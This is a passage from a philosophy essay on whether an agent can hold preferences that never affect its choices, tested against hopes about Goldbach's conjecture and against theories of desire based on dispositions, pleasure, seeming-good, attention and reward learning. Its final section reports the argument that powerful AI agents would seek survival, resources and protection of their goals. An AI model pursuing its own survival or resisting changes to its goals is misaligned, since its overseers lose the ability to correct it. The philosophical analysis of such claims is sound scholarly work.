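Someone asleep on a train still wants to get home, although they are doing nothing about it. This suggests that having a goal means being disposed to act in certain ways, whether or not the agent ever does. According to Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, most philosophers since Hume have assumed some view of this kind, but few have defended it in detail. On such a view, Vera might have the preference that behaviourists deny she has, because a person can have a disposition that never shows in their behaviour.

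### The definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with a simple version, in which p stands for any statement:

An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p.

Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. She still wants one, because she would get one if it were easier. The definition gives the wrong result for a woman with a stutter, however. She is disposed to act so as to stutter, and she doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that mentions beliefs:

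An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to do anything that it believes is likely to bring about p.

The encyclopedia credits this kind of theory to the philosopher Michael Smith. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes a passage from Smith's 1994 book that contrasts desires with beliefs. According to Smith, when a person has a perception with the content that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring p about.

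Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality* that Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief together in his book *Inquiry* (1984). A person desires P if, in a world where all their beliefs were true, the things they are disposed to do "would tend to bring it about that P". Believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs were true. For example, Nora opens a tin because she wants tea and believes there is tea inside. Her action would get her tea in a world where that belief was true, even if the tin is actually empty.

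### Every mathematical truth or none

None of these philosophers seems to have applied the definitions to G, so the results here are inferences. Under Stalnaker's definition, the result depends on what "tend to bring it about" means.

The definition could require only that P holds in the relevant worlds once the agent has acted. If G is true, it holds in every possible world, so it holds after Vera makes tea, goes to bed or does anything else she is disposed to do. By this definition she wants G to be true. But so do Felix and his dog, and all three also want every other mathematical truth. If G is false, all three want it to be false. Stalnaker might accept this, since on his account there is only one necessary truth to want. But Felix then wants whichever answer is correct, so the definition doesn't capture what he hopes for.

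Mathematical mistakes create a further problem. Many people believe that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. No possible world makes all of such a person's beliefs true, so any claim about what would happen in such a world is trivially true. That person would therefore want everything, including both the truth and the falsity of G, unless Stalnaker separates the mistaken belief from the person's other beliefs. Pineda-Oliva's version in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (2021) avoids this by requiring only the agent's relevant beliefs, perceptions and memories to be accurate. The relevant ones are about where to find the thing or how to get it, so a mistake about 91 is irrelevant to whether someone wants a mango. Vera, however, has no beliefs about how to make G true.

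"Tend to bring it about" could instead mean making a difference, so that P would hold if the agent acted and might not hold otherwise. No action does this for G. Nobody then wants G to be true, and nobody wants any other mathematical statement to be true either, however sincerely they say that they do. (Functional decision theorists would make an exception for statements that depend on an agent's own output, but G does not appear to be one.)

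The definition that mentions beliefs leads to the same choice. Vera thinks that G is 99% likely to be true whether she makes tea or coffee. If that counts as believing that each act is "likely to bring about" G, then to want G she would have to be disposed to do everything, and nobody is. If it doesn't count, she believes no action is likely to bring about G, so she is trivially disposed to take every such action. By that test, everyone wants G to be true and also wants it to be false. If the test requires at least one such action, nobody wants either.

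One condition in Sinhababu's *What desire is* (2005) is empty in this way. It says that someone who desires B will take an action if she has in mind the belief that it can bring B about. Vera and Felix both satisfy this condition for G because neither ever has such a belief. Sinhababu adds a second condition about pleasure, and in a case like G, that condition alone would have to determine whether someone has the desire.

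Smith's own wording fits Vera better, at least in part. Suppose she reads what looks like a convincing counterexample to G. Her belief in G would tend to disappear, while her hope would tend to survive, as Smith requires of a desire. The hope fails only his last requirement, because it doesn't dispose her to bring G about. A case from Sobel and Copp suggests that we can't simply drop that requirement and count whatever survives contrary appearances as a desire. Jim is so sure that 2 + 2 = 4 that no appearance will shake him. Sobel and Copp use the case to show that Smith's test would wrongly deny that Jim has a belief. But if survival were enough for a desire, the test would also imply that Jim wants 2 + 2 to equal 4, merely because he is certain that it does.

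### The button

People often want the temperature to drop on a hot day, though they can do nothing about it. Pineda-Oliva counts this as a desire provided the person would try to lower the temperature if they came to believe they could. By the same test, an agent wants G to be true if it would press a button that it believed would make G true.

The test distinguishes Vera from Felix. Suppose, as before, that the truth of G is worth 1,000 to Vera and its falsity is worth 1,000 to Felix, and that both think G is 99% likely to be true if nobody presses the button. If the button made G true, Vera would sacrifice up to 10 units to press it, and Felix would sacrifice up to 10 to stop her. If it made G false, Felix would sacrifice up to 990 units to press it, and Vera would sacrifice up to 990 to stop him. Someone who did not care about G would sacrifice nothing in any of these cases. The invariance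 proof doesn't apply, because all of them now think that the probability of G depends on what they do.

Smith similarly suggested that someone who desires p should be willing to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. In a lottery for G, the truth of G would be the prize, whereas in the bets described earlier it determined who got the money. Sobel and Copp object that people want some things that they believe nobody can award. The truth of G is clearly one of these, so Vera would buy a ticket only if the organisers deceived her.

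A button that cools the air outside is possible, but no possible world contains a button that makes G true. This is a problem for Stalnaker's definition, which considers what an agent's actions would achieve if its beliefs were true. If Vera comes to believe in the button for G, her beliefs can't all be true, and the definition is empty again. The version credited to Smith avoids the problem because it depends only on what she would do if she had the belief. Stalnaker could get the same result by allowing impossible worlds, but then he would have to give up his account of content.

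The belief would also conflict with more of Vera's other opinions. To believe in a weather button, she needs only one new opinion about one machine, but to believe in a button for G, she has to think that a person can change which numbers are sums of two primes. If she thinks that the computer searches up to 4 × 10^18 might come out differently after she presses it, it is doubtful that she still means the same thing by "prime". She may only expect computers to print different results, in which case pressing the button shows that she wants them to print those results.

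Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives a more general reason to reject the test. Milligan argues that philosophers have allowed too much to count as a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off a disposition. Galen Strawson had already proposed that turning something into an agent can't count. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first arranged it into an opera lover. Milligan adds that a change in an agent's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which actions would bring about something the agent desires, can't count either. Gandhi might have committed murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable and that the moment was right, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition.

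Vera's coming to believe in the button is not allowed, because it would change her beliefs about which actions would bring about what she wants. At most, she is disposed to acquire a disposition to press. Milligan concludes from such cases that a person can have a desire without any disposition to act on it, not that people lack these desires.

The Gandhi example supports one half of this rule more than the other. If he came to think murder desirable, his goals would have changed. But a thirsty visitor who learns which door leads to the kitchen has the same goal as before. It seems natural to say that she was disposed all along to go wherever she thought there was water, which explains why she goes through that door once she learns where it leads. Milligan reports that some commentators, including Smith, consider it a quibble to distinguish having a disposition from being disposed to acquire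 one. The reply is that the distinction matters in ethics, because a person with a vicious disposition may be corrupt, while a person who would only acquire one under some condition is at worst weak.

But unlike Vera, the visitor has other relevant dispositions before anyone tells her about the door. She would look around, listen for a tap or ask her host. Vera isn't looking for ways to make G true. If the button belief is ruled out, a dispositional theorist has no other disposition of Vera's to cite.

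The belief might also create the preference that the test is supposed to detect. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis discusses things that lack a disposition but would gain it as soon as the test conditions arrived. For example, a sorcerer might be ready to turn a steel cup into glass the moment anyone strikes it. The cup would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile now. Similarly, a person with no interest in G might hear about the button and be so thrilled by the idea of controlling arithmetic that she starts to care about G and presses the button.

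The test can also go wrong in the other direction. Perhaps Vera likes G partly because nobody decided it, and she would lose interest if she thought somebody could. She would then not press the button, even though she now wants G to be true.

To deal with both cases, one can require that the new belief leave the agent's goals unchanged. This is easy to state for an agent that stores its credences separately from its utilities. An engineer could change its credence in G given that it presses the button, leave the utilities alone and see what it does. For a person, it is much less clear which changes would leave the goals alone. Even the artificial agent seems to pose a problem for a dispositional theorist, who holds that the agent wants G because it is disposed to press the button. The agent would press the button because of the utility it already assigned to G. Pressing it therefore looks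 like evidence that the agent wants G, and the utility looks like a better candidate for what makes that true.

The button also affects whether Vera's preference is inert or dormant. People sometimes acquire absurd beliefs, so Vera could come to believe in the button, and her preference is therefore dormant. A perfect reasoner could never believe in the button, so its preference would be inert unless damage to its reasoning counts as a situation it could face. A dispositional theorist who doesn't count such damage would have to say that a reasoner prone to delusions can want G to be true but a perfect one can't, even if both rank the outcomes the same way.

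### Pi, birth and the committee

Timothy Schroeder, like Mark Schroeder, has written about wanting pi to be rational. He used the example in 2004 to argue against theories that define desire by dispositions to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection, a person might want pi to be rational, want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. These desires do not seem to consist in dispositions to act, or even in what the person would do if they foolishly thought that acting could help, so the objection is also aimed at the button test.

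The three cases cause trouble for different reasons. Someone who wishes they had never been born has to exist in order to act on that wish, although other people could have prevented the birth. In the committee case, the candidate wants the committee to approve of her regardless of what she does, so pressing a button that forced it to choose her would get its approval but not in the way she wanted. The pi case is the most like G, except that the person knows that pi is irrational.

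After a proof of G, Felix would be in that position too. Like Jeffrey, Pineda-Oliva holds that people do not normally desire what they believe is already the case, and argues that dispositional theories explain this well, since nobody is disposed to bring such things about. By the button test, Vera would stop wanting G to be true once she learned that it was, because she would have no use for a button that made it true. Felix would still press a button that made G false if he believed in one. The test therefore distinguishes them even when both are certain of G, which Jeffrey's desirabilities could not do.

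One reply to Schroeder is that these attitudes are wishes, not desires. In a review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*, Behme suggests that most of the counterexamples work only if "desire" is broad enough to include wishes. A theory of desire in a narrower sense may escape them. The distinction fits how people talk, since "I wish I had never been born" sounds much more natural than "I want never to have been born".

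The reply protects the definition but doesn't answer the original question about G. If Vera wishes that G were true and Felix wishes that it were false, something about them must make this so, and by the theorist's own account it isn't a disposition to act. The reply does allow Vera to have a preference without a desire. Pineda-Oliva separates the two for independent reasons, because someone who has to choose between two things they dislike can prefer one without desiring it. A dispositional theorist could therefore accept that Vera prefers G to be true and deny only that the truth of G is one of her goals.

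Milligan would object to calling such a preference a mere wish. A bereaved person wants someone back and knows that nothing can be done, but the desire is still serious. Milligan calls such desires helpless and distinguishes them from whimsical ones, which concern something that the person doesn't value for its own sake and doesn't think a good life requires. Vera cares about G for its own sake, so even if whimsical desires were not real desires, that would be no objection to her.

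Milligan argues that even whimsical desires can be real, using the example of a man whose best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is just water. The man hopes that his friend is right and, once he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. He may have no interest in the planet, but the friendship makes his desire serious. Similarly, if a friend of Vera's had spent thirty years on a proof of G, she might want G to be true for the friend's sake. It would be hard to deny that this desire was real. But she could do a lot for her friend, such as checking the proof or paying the rent, whereas the preference she holds for its own sake has no comparable person who would benefit.

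Another reply is that people in Schroeder's cases do have the dispositions. In *Are there passive desires?*, Wall (2009) defends the view that anyone who desires p is disposed to act in ways they believe will bring p about. The hard cases for this view are "self-passive" desires, such as wanting a committee to choose you without your having to do anything, or wanting your child to pass her exams on her own. A parent with the second desire would seem to be disposed to help, but with that help the child would not pass on her own. Wall argues that a close look at what these desires are for, when we say that people have them, and what the view claims shows that such cases are not counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wall for the reply that the dispositions exist even if moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on them.

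The parent could send the tutor home or hide the answer book, and either would make it more likely that the child passes on her own. The candidate could ask her influential uncle not to call the committee.

A disposition that comes from a desire can also be selective. In an example from *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019), Millie wants to drink milk but leaves the only milk in the refrigerator because it is spoiled. She still wants to drink milk, though not just any milk will do. Similarly, the parent wants a pass, but not one she arranged herself.

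The same cannot be said of a Vera who would refuse to press the button because she wants G to be true without anyone making it true. Millie would drink fresh milk if there were any. On Grant and Phillips-Brown's definition, an agent with a selective disposition must be disposed to get what she wants in at least some ways, and this Vera is not disposed to do so in any way. Nor can she protect G from interference, as the parent protects the exam, because nobody can interfere with the prime numbers. She might grab Felix's arm if she believed that his button would make G false, but that belief would be unreasonable. Even a Vera who wants G to be true in any way at all will never act on her disposition as long as she is reasonable.

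### A job that no desire could do

Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, define a desire as a state whose function is to cause its own satisfaction. On this view, a desire needn't dispose the agent to do anything, because something can have a function that it doesn't perform. For example, an eye that has been blind since birth still has the function of seeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the functional view helps with a case that troubles other dispositional theories. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the belief makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. On the functional view, his disposition doesn't amount to a desire because causing double faults is not the belief's function.

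The view looks promising for G because it does not require a button or a deluded agent. Vera's hope could have the function of making G true even though it will never do so.

On the usual account, however, a biological function depends on history. Eyes are for seeing because seeing helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, but no state of anybody's ancestors ever made G true. A defender can reply that the relevant history is that of a general capacity to form desires and act on them. This capacity was useful to our ancestors, and each new desire gets the function of bringing about whatever it is a desire for. Something like this must be correct if the theory is to cover modern desires, since nobody's distant ancestors wanted a driving licence. Vera's hope would then have the function of making G true, and Felix's would have the function of making it false.

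This job is odd because no desire could do it, however well the desire worked. A blind eye fails because something is wrong with it, and other eyes succeed, but Vera's hope would fail even if nothing were wrong with it. Her hope is more like a charm made to keep the rain away. No charm could do that, but this one still has that purpose because its maker intended it. An artificial agent could get a purpose in the same way. Two programmers might write programs that always behave identically, one meant to have the truth of G as a goal and the other its falsity. The parts of the two programs would then have different purposes.

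Vera has no maker whose intentions we could consult. The general capacity might explain why her hope has the function of bringing about whatever it is a hope for, but this assumes that it is already a hope that G is true rather than false. We can tell what an ordinary desire is for by looking at what it leads a person to do and which results make them stop. Vera's hope doesn't lead her to try to make G true, so something else about her must make it a hope for G.

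## Goals as feelings, attention, learning or stored representations

Vera never tries to make G true, but she may have feelings about it. If a colleague told them G had been proved, she would be delighted and Felix would be crushed. Several theories of desire start from such differences, and on those theories a person can want something without being disposed to do anything about it.

### Creatures that feel but cannot act

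In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines a race of intelligent creatures called the Weather Watchers, who stand rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and emotions, but they cannot move or even decide what to think about, and they know they cannot change the weather. Strawson claims they can still want the sun to shine.

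A Weather Watcher never makes choices, so its preferences cannot affect any. If Strawson is right, preferences that cannot affect choices are possible even when they are about ordinary things such as sunshine.

Strawson thinks that wanting is tied to pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple theory of this kind, which amounts to the following:

An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to enjoy it when p seems true and to dislike it when p seems false.

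Vera then wants G to be true because she would be pleased if it seemed true and upset if it seemed false. Felix would react the opposite way. Someone who only wanted to know the answer would be pleased either way.

Carolyn Morillo used brain science to reach a related view. She reasoned that desires explain actions and so must be separate from them, and she concluded that the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system starts actions. She identified this release with pleasure, so in her theory desires are episodes of pleasure. Presumably Vera would want G to be true whenever the thought of its truth pleased her, and Felix would want it to be false whenever the thought of an exception pleased him. But Morillo picked out these episodes because they cause actions. Vera's pleasure causes no action aimed at G, so it would count as a desire only because it resembles episodes that do cause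 actions.

The pleasure condition in Sinhababu's definition of desire is easier to apply to G, because a person can meet it in any of four ways: feeling pleasure when the thing desired becomes more probable, feeling pleasure when vividly imagining it, feeling displeasure when it becomes less probable, or feeling displeasure when vividly imagining the opposite. A new computer search might please Vera slightly by raising her credence in G. It is less clear that she could vividly imagine G being true, because if she pictures a headline or a finished proof on a blackboard, she is picturing people finding out that G is true.

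*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) retells a story from Hume about how vividness affects the passions. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states, but he told the Athenians only that it would greatly benefit the city. Aristides, whom they trusted to hear the details, reported that the plan was advantageous but unjust, and they voted against it. Hume thought they might have voted differently if they had been able to picture ruling the sea, because vivid images make passions more violent. The truth of G is even harder to picture than an unspecified advantage, so someone could care a good deal about it and feel very little.

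### Whether the feeling is the wanting

Pleasure may be only a symptom of desire. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that the Weather Watchers can want things, but asks why pleasure should be any more essential to wanting than action is. If a creature can want things without being able to act, perhaps it can also want things without being able to feel. Roughley calls such creatures Disaffected Weather Watchers. They set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them, but feel nothing either way.

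Roughley also points out that people usually know what they want without having to watch their own reactions. If wanting G to be true were just a disposition to be pleased by the news, Vera might have to wait for news to find out what she hoped for. A person could also have the disposition without the want. Someone might be disposed to enjoy an experience available only on Alpha Centauri, but they cannot want it if they have no concept of it.

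Vera's delight at a proof seems to need an explanation, and the obvious one is that she had hoped G was true. If her hope were just a disposition to feel that delight, it would explain the delight only as a glass's fragility explains its breaking. We could also imagine a drug that made people euphoric whenever they came to believe G. Someone who took it unknowingly would have the right disposition, but it would be strange to say that they had started hoping G was true by taking it.

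Sinhababu describes the Neutrals, who behave exactly as we do but never feel pleasure or displeasure. A Neutral father, for example, snatches his baby away from a busy road without any fear. Sinhababu holds that the Neutrals act but have no desires. One of his readers replied that they obviously do have desires, and invented the Listful, who have all our feelings about candy and their children's welfare but never do anything to get what they feel warmly about. Sinhababu and the reader agreed that the Listful lack desires.

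Vera is in a better position than the Listful, because they do nothing about candy even when it is within reach, whereas nothing she can do would help G. She might feel exactly as they do and still be someone who would act if she could.

Feelings about G can also change what a person chooses. Suppose Vera and Felix both like to cheer themselves up on the way to work. Vera daydreams about a world without exceptions to G, and Felix daydreams about finding an exception. They value cheerfulness equally and differ only in their preferences about G, so on this description those preferences are not inert. As with honest answers about G, one could instead say that they like different daydreams, and then their preferences about G are not needed to explain their choices. The Weather Watchers can't choose their daydreams, so their preferences are inert on either description.

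### Seeing the truth of G as good

Other philosophers hold that to want something is to see it as good. In the simplest version, a desire is a belief that the thing is good. David Lewis argued that one form of this idea leads to contradictions within decision theory. People also often believe that something would be good without wanting it. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie therefore compare desire to perception. On their view, p *seems* good to a person who wants it, whatever that person believes about p.

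Oddie defends this view in Lauria and Deonna's collection by comparing two characters. Radioman, who comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, turns on every radio within reach. He doesn't enjoy the sound, sees nothing good in it and would be just as happy if radios did not exist. Radiowoman also turns on every radio she can reach, but it seems good to her that a radio is on, and she is satisfied when she hears it. According to Oddie, only Radiowoman wants the radios to be on, although the two have the same disposition to act.

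Vera and Felix could differ in the same way. The truth of G might seem good to Vera because she finds a rule without exceptions beautiful, while its falsity might seem good to Felix because he likes the idea of a pattern that holds for trillions of cases and then fails. They don't have to think they can do anything about G for this to happen, and how it seems to them may be inaccurate. Oddie compares misleading desires to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal. If it does not matter whether G is true, both mathematicians are under an illusion, but they still want different things.

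In another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue that seeming good is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. Their character Pauline wants to see a new film that has divided the critics. She will be glad she went if the film is good and regret it if it is bad, and since she has no idea which to expect, going does not seem good to her. Another character, Pollyanna, is on her way to prison for something she did not do. She sees the good side of going, which is that she will have plenty of time to read, but she does not want to go.

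A more serious problem for Vera's case is that people keep their desires during dreamless sleep, when nothing seems good or bad to them. Vera might hope that G is true for forty years and think about it once a month. A defender could reply that G would seem good to her whenever she thought about it. Döring and Eker answer that this reply gives up the claim that a desire always comes with a positive evaluation, because the disposition might not show itself for the whole time she has the desire. Their objection is fair against Stampe's wording, but it does not apply to a weaker theory on which a lasting preference for G is a lasting tendency for G to seem good. The weaker theory still distinguishes Vera from Felix.

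Sinhababu objects that desires can conflict in ways that representations of the world cannot. A man may want to have dinner with his girlfriend's parents because he would like to meet them, and also want to avoid it because the idea makes him nervous. He can stay in this state indefinitely, whereas someone who notices that they hold two contradictory beliefs will usually drop one. Vera might similarly have some sympathy for Felix's exception. But a dinner can seem good in one way and bad in another without contradiction, and so can the truth of G.

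### Where attention goes

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in a pattern of attention. A person desires p in this sense if the thought of p keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, so that they keep noticing things that seem to count in favour of p. Vera would keep thinking about how beautiful a rule without exceptions is, and Felix about how exciting an exception would be.

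Scanlon offers this only as one way of having a desire, and it covers only desires that are currently active. To cover Vera while she is asleep or busy, one would have to add that her attention tends to go this way when nothing else occupies it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that Scanlon considers too narrow a range of attention. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will also notice news of the game and people talking about it. For G, however, these wider effects do not distinguish Vera from Felix. Both would look up at the word "Goldbach" in a conversation across the room, and so would someone who only wanted to know the answer. The two mathematicians differ in which answer each sees in a favourable light. So for G, attention adds little to the theory that desire is an appearance of goodness, and it has the same problem with Pollyanna, who also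 keeps thinking of reasons to be glad about prison.

### Learning from news about G

Timothy Schroeder, who objected to action-based theories with the example of wanting pi to be rational, holds that desire requires neither action nor feeling. Like Morillo, he thinks the brain's reward system is the common cause of the things we associate with desire, but he argues that its activity causes pleasure and is not itself pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence for his view. Rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs produce pleasure without going through the system.

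According to Schroeder, the system drives reward-based learning, an unconscious process that strengthens the tendencies that led to a reward. To want p is to use representations of p as rewards in this process. Suppose Vera and Felix are walking by the river when they hear a convincing rumour that G has been proved. If Vera's brain treats the thought that G is true as a reward, she becomes slightly more inclined to walk there again, and if Felix's brain treats it as a punishment, he becomes slightly less inclined to. Neither of them is trying to affect G, and they may not notice that their habits have changed.

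On this theory, Vera's preference is dormant if she can form habits, since the rumour would lead her and Felix to choose different walks. The same preference would be inert in a creature that could learn but never move. The theory also allows a strong preference to have weak effects, because the ordinary signs of desire are only effects that learning happens to have.

The main objection is that almost nobody would recognise this as desire. A creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to act, provided that representations of sunshine drove its learning. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind whose hidden nature science has to discover, as chemists discovered what water is. But chemists began with samples that everyone agreed were water. A creature with none of the familiar signs of desire is not an agreed sample, so using it to show that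 inert preferences exist would assume what is in question.

Many philosophers avoid choosing a single essential feature of desire. On holistic theories, a person has a desire if they have enough of the features that usually go together, such as tendencies to act, feel, attend and judge things good. Vera could lack the tendency to act and easily have enough of the others. These theories fit her well, though they leave it vague how many features she could lose before she stopped wanting G to be true.

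### Wishing and choosing

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates wish from choice. He says people can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, and for things their own efforts could not achieve, such as victory for a particular athlete or actor. They cannot choose these things, because choice follows deliberation, and people deliberate only about what they could do themselves. Aristotle lists eternal facts among the things nobody deliberates about, and his example is the mathematical fact that no unit, however small, exactly measures both the side and the diagonal of a square.

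Aristotle does not discuss whether people can wish for such a fact to be otherwise, but it seems that they can, since he allows wishes for the impossible. Vera would then have a wish about G that she could never turn into a choice.

Kant drew a similar line in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. A desire is a choice if the person is conscious of being able to bring about its object, and a wish if they are not. But he also defined the capacity for desire as a capacity to cause things by representing them, and a futile wish does not cause its object. He replied in a note to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* that someone who wishes to undo the past knows it is hopeless, yet their mind still strains towards the object, and the strain can exhaust them. He suggested that this straining is useful because people discover their powers by trying them. If they never strained after anything until they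 were sure of getting it, they would leave most of their powers unused. That would explain why a mind capable of acting also produces wishes like Vera's, on which it can never act.

Döring and Eker defend a modern version of the distinction. They argue that a person cannot desire something while believing that nothing the person could do in any possible situation would help to bring it about. They therefore conclude that an ancient Greek mathematician who hopes that pi will turn out to be irrational has a wish rather than a desire, and they conclude the same about the Weather Watchers.

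Under the rule, whether an attitude is a wish or a desire depends on what the person believes, so the distinction matters less for G than it seems to. A mathematician who had never considered whether anyone could influence G might desire that it be true. If he then considered the question, his desire would become a wish, but he would still rank the two outcomes the same way and be just as disappointed by a counterexample. Calling Vera's attitude a wish therefore describes only her belief about what she can influence.

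Döring and Eker also suggest what makes an attitude a wish for one thing rather than its opposite. Their Weather Watcher Wendy is in favour of snow and averse to rain. If she could imagine things at will and thought that imagining snow would produce it, she would imagine snow. She would not do the same for rain. Wendy can never imagine anything at will, but they hold that both claims are true because of her present psychology, which includes dispositions that can never show. One can accept both claims and still ask what in Wendy makes them true. Her liking for snow seems a good answer, and she has it whether or not anyone asks what she would do in an impossible situation.

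Milligan distinguishes serious helpless desires from whimsical ones. Serious helpless desires usually do affect behaviour. Grieving people, for example, do many things they know will not bring anyone back. If Vera cares deeply about G, she might reread old papers on prime numbers or go quiet when she hears a rumour of a counterexample, without thinking that this helps. So the clearest cases of wanting with no disposition to act at all are whimsical, and the more seriously Vera takes G, the more likely her hope is to affect her behaviour.

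Milligan thinks a person can want any state of affairs they can make sense of. On this view, anyone who understands G can want it to be true. The view also suggests that the man who hopes his friend's paper is right cannot want its claim about the distant planet to be true until he understands that claim. Wanting G to be true seems to require some representation of G, and that representation might be enough by itself.

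### A term that no part of the program reads

Suppose a program always picks the act with the highest expected utility. Its memory also contains a term that adds 1,000 if G is true, but the programmer forgot to connect this term, so no part of the program ever reads it. The program feels nothing, and G plays no part in its attention or learning. Does the program prefer that G be true?

Unlike this program, two others do read their terms. One adds 1,000 if G is true, and the other adds 1,000 if G is false. All three have a credence of 0.99 in G and pick an act worth 10 over an act worth 7, because the contribution of G cancels out. An engineer then makes each of them believe there is a button that subtracts 5 units when pressed.

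| Program | Act worth 10 or 7 | Presses a button to make G true | Presses a button to make G false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a term for G being true | 10 | yes | no |
| Reads a term for G being false | 10 | no | yes |
| Stores either term and never reads it | 10 | no | no |

In perfect reasoners, any preferences about G would still be inert, but the engineer's test shows a difference in how the programs work. In the first two, the term for G helps determine how good each outcome is, just as the 10 and the 7 do. This difference was already present whenever the program calculated that G contributed 990, or 10, to the value of both acts.

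The unread term has no such role, and there is good reason to think that storing it is not enough to make it a preference. A program designed to predict Felix might store a complete list of what he values, including 1,000 if G is false, without itself wanting G to be false. The same term could describe someone else's preference in one program and be the program's own preference in another, and only the way each program uses the term could make that difference.

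People still have desires while they sleep, and those desires are connected to the rest of their mind and will affect their plans and feelings once they wake up. The unread term would not affect anything, however long the program ran, unless an engineer rewired the program. If that possibility were enough to give the program a preference, it would also have every other preference an engineer could give it.

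Putting the term inside a conscious being would not help either. Strawson describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole, which sorts circles from squares because each shape falls through only one of them. He then considers a being that can hear and that sorts shapes with the same kind of mechanism. He denies that its sorting is a mental ability, because its capacity for experience plays no part in the sorting. Similarly, a chip in Vera's skull that stored "1,000 if G is false" and was connected to nothing would not give her a second, secret hope.

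Strawson would go further and deny that any of the three programs has a preference. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and holds that only mental beings have mental properties. He presents this as an intuition, not an argument. Someone who shares it can still accept that the first two programs, but not the third, contain something that functions as a preference.

It is also unclear what would make the unread term mean G. If the term calls the same routine that the program uses elsewhere to recognise primes, that is a reason to interpret it as being about primes. But nothing comparable determines whether the 1,000 counts for or against G, since some programs look for the highest total, while others treat the numbers as penalties and look for the lowest. A program that reads the term settles this by how it chooses. If nothing reads the term, an engineer could connect it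 either way without being mistaken about what the program had preferred.

The programmer's intentions could show what the term was for, just as a maker's intentions give a charm against rain its purpose. But a thing can have a purpose without fulfilling it, like a heater that nobody has plugged in.

Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers are a harder case because something in them uses the standard. Roughley takes wanting to be the attitude expressed by "Let it be the case that p", and argues that it requires a capacity to have beliefs but neither action nor feeling. One could try to build this into a fourth program, with a routine that compares the program's belief about G with a stored standard and records "met" or "not met", though nothing else in the program would use the record.

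A weather forecaster also compares a stored statement with the facts and records whether they match. A forecast differs from a standard because the forecaster should give it up when the facts contradict it. The fourth program might keep its stored statement whatever it came to believe, but it might also keep a failed forecast if nobody had written code to delete it. The Disaffected Weather Watchers are supposed to understand that the weather has fallen short of their standard. A program that could understand this would have a preference on Roughley's view, and its understanding would be a real difference between wanting G and wanting its negation. Recording "not met" does not give a program that understanding.

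An inert preference about G therefore has a basis in the agent if G plays a part in how the agent feels, judges or evaluates, and would play the opposite part if the agent wanted G to be false. A Weather Watcher that would be glad to learn that G is true has such a basis, and so does a perfect reasoner that includes G in its evaluation of every outcome. The unread term has no such basis, and neither does a program that chooses between stored totals of 1,000 and 997, if an engineer worked out those totals in advance and left no separate trace of G. If Vera and Felix had all the same feelings, thoughts and inner processes, and differed only in the utilities somebody had written next to their names, nothing about either of them would make those utilities correct.

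## What an inert final goal gives an agent reason to do

Suppose an agent can have an inert final goal. Vera is a computer program that maximises expected utility by the causal method, has a credence of 0.99 in G and adds 1,000 to the value of any outcome in which G is true. The goal has a real basis in how she works, because she uses that 1,000 in every evaluation, but by the invariance proof it never changes how she ranks her acts. Writers on artificial intelligence often argue that a powerful agent would have reasons to survive, gather resources and protect its goals from change, almost whatever those goals were. If the goal is the truth of G, the first two reasons disappear and the third can become a reason to change the goal.

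### Promoting a goal

According to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, almost everyone accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has such a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes.

On the most familiar account, an act promotes a goal when it raises the goal's probability. This requires a baseline, and one suggestion is the goal's probability if the agent does nothing. Sharadin's counterexample is Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only if he then does nothing at all. Doing nothing helps Artie, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore prefers to compare acts with each other, so that doing A rather than B promotes a goal if and only if the goal is more probable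 given A than given B.

For G, the choice between these versions makes no difference, because Vera's credence is 0.99 on both sides of every comparison. Another version compares the probability just before the act with the probability just after it. If these probabilities are credences, a search that finds no counterexample would, oddly, count as promoting the truth of G, because it raises Vera's credence in G, even though it only gives her evidence. Sharadin rejects this version for other reasons.

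On a rival account, which does not need probabilities, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Someone who wants to count all the sand on a beach, for example, promotes that goal with each grain they count. Sharadin points out that an agent can then promote even an impossible goal. Nobody can achieve the goal of achieving nothing, but a person can get closer to it by ruining one of their other projects. If G is true, Felix's goal is impossible too, but he can't promote it even on this account. He can't bring the world any closer to containing an exception, since no act removes even one of the ways of writing an even number as the sum of two primes.

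### Survival and resources

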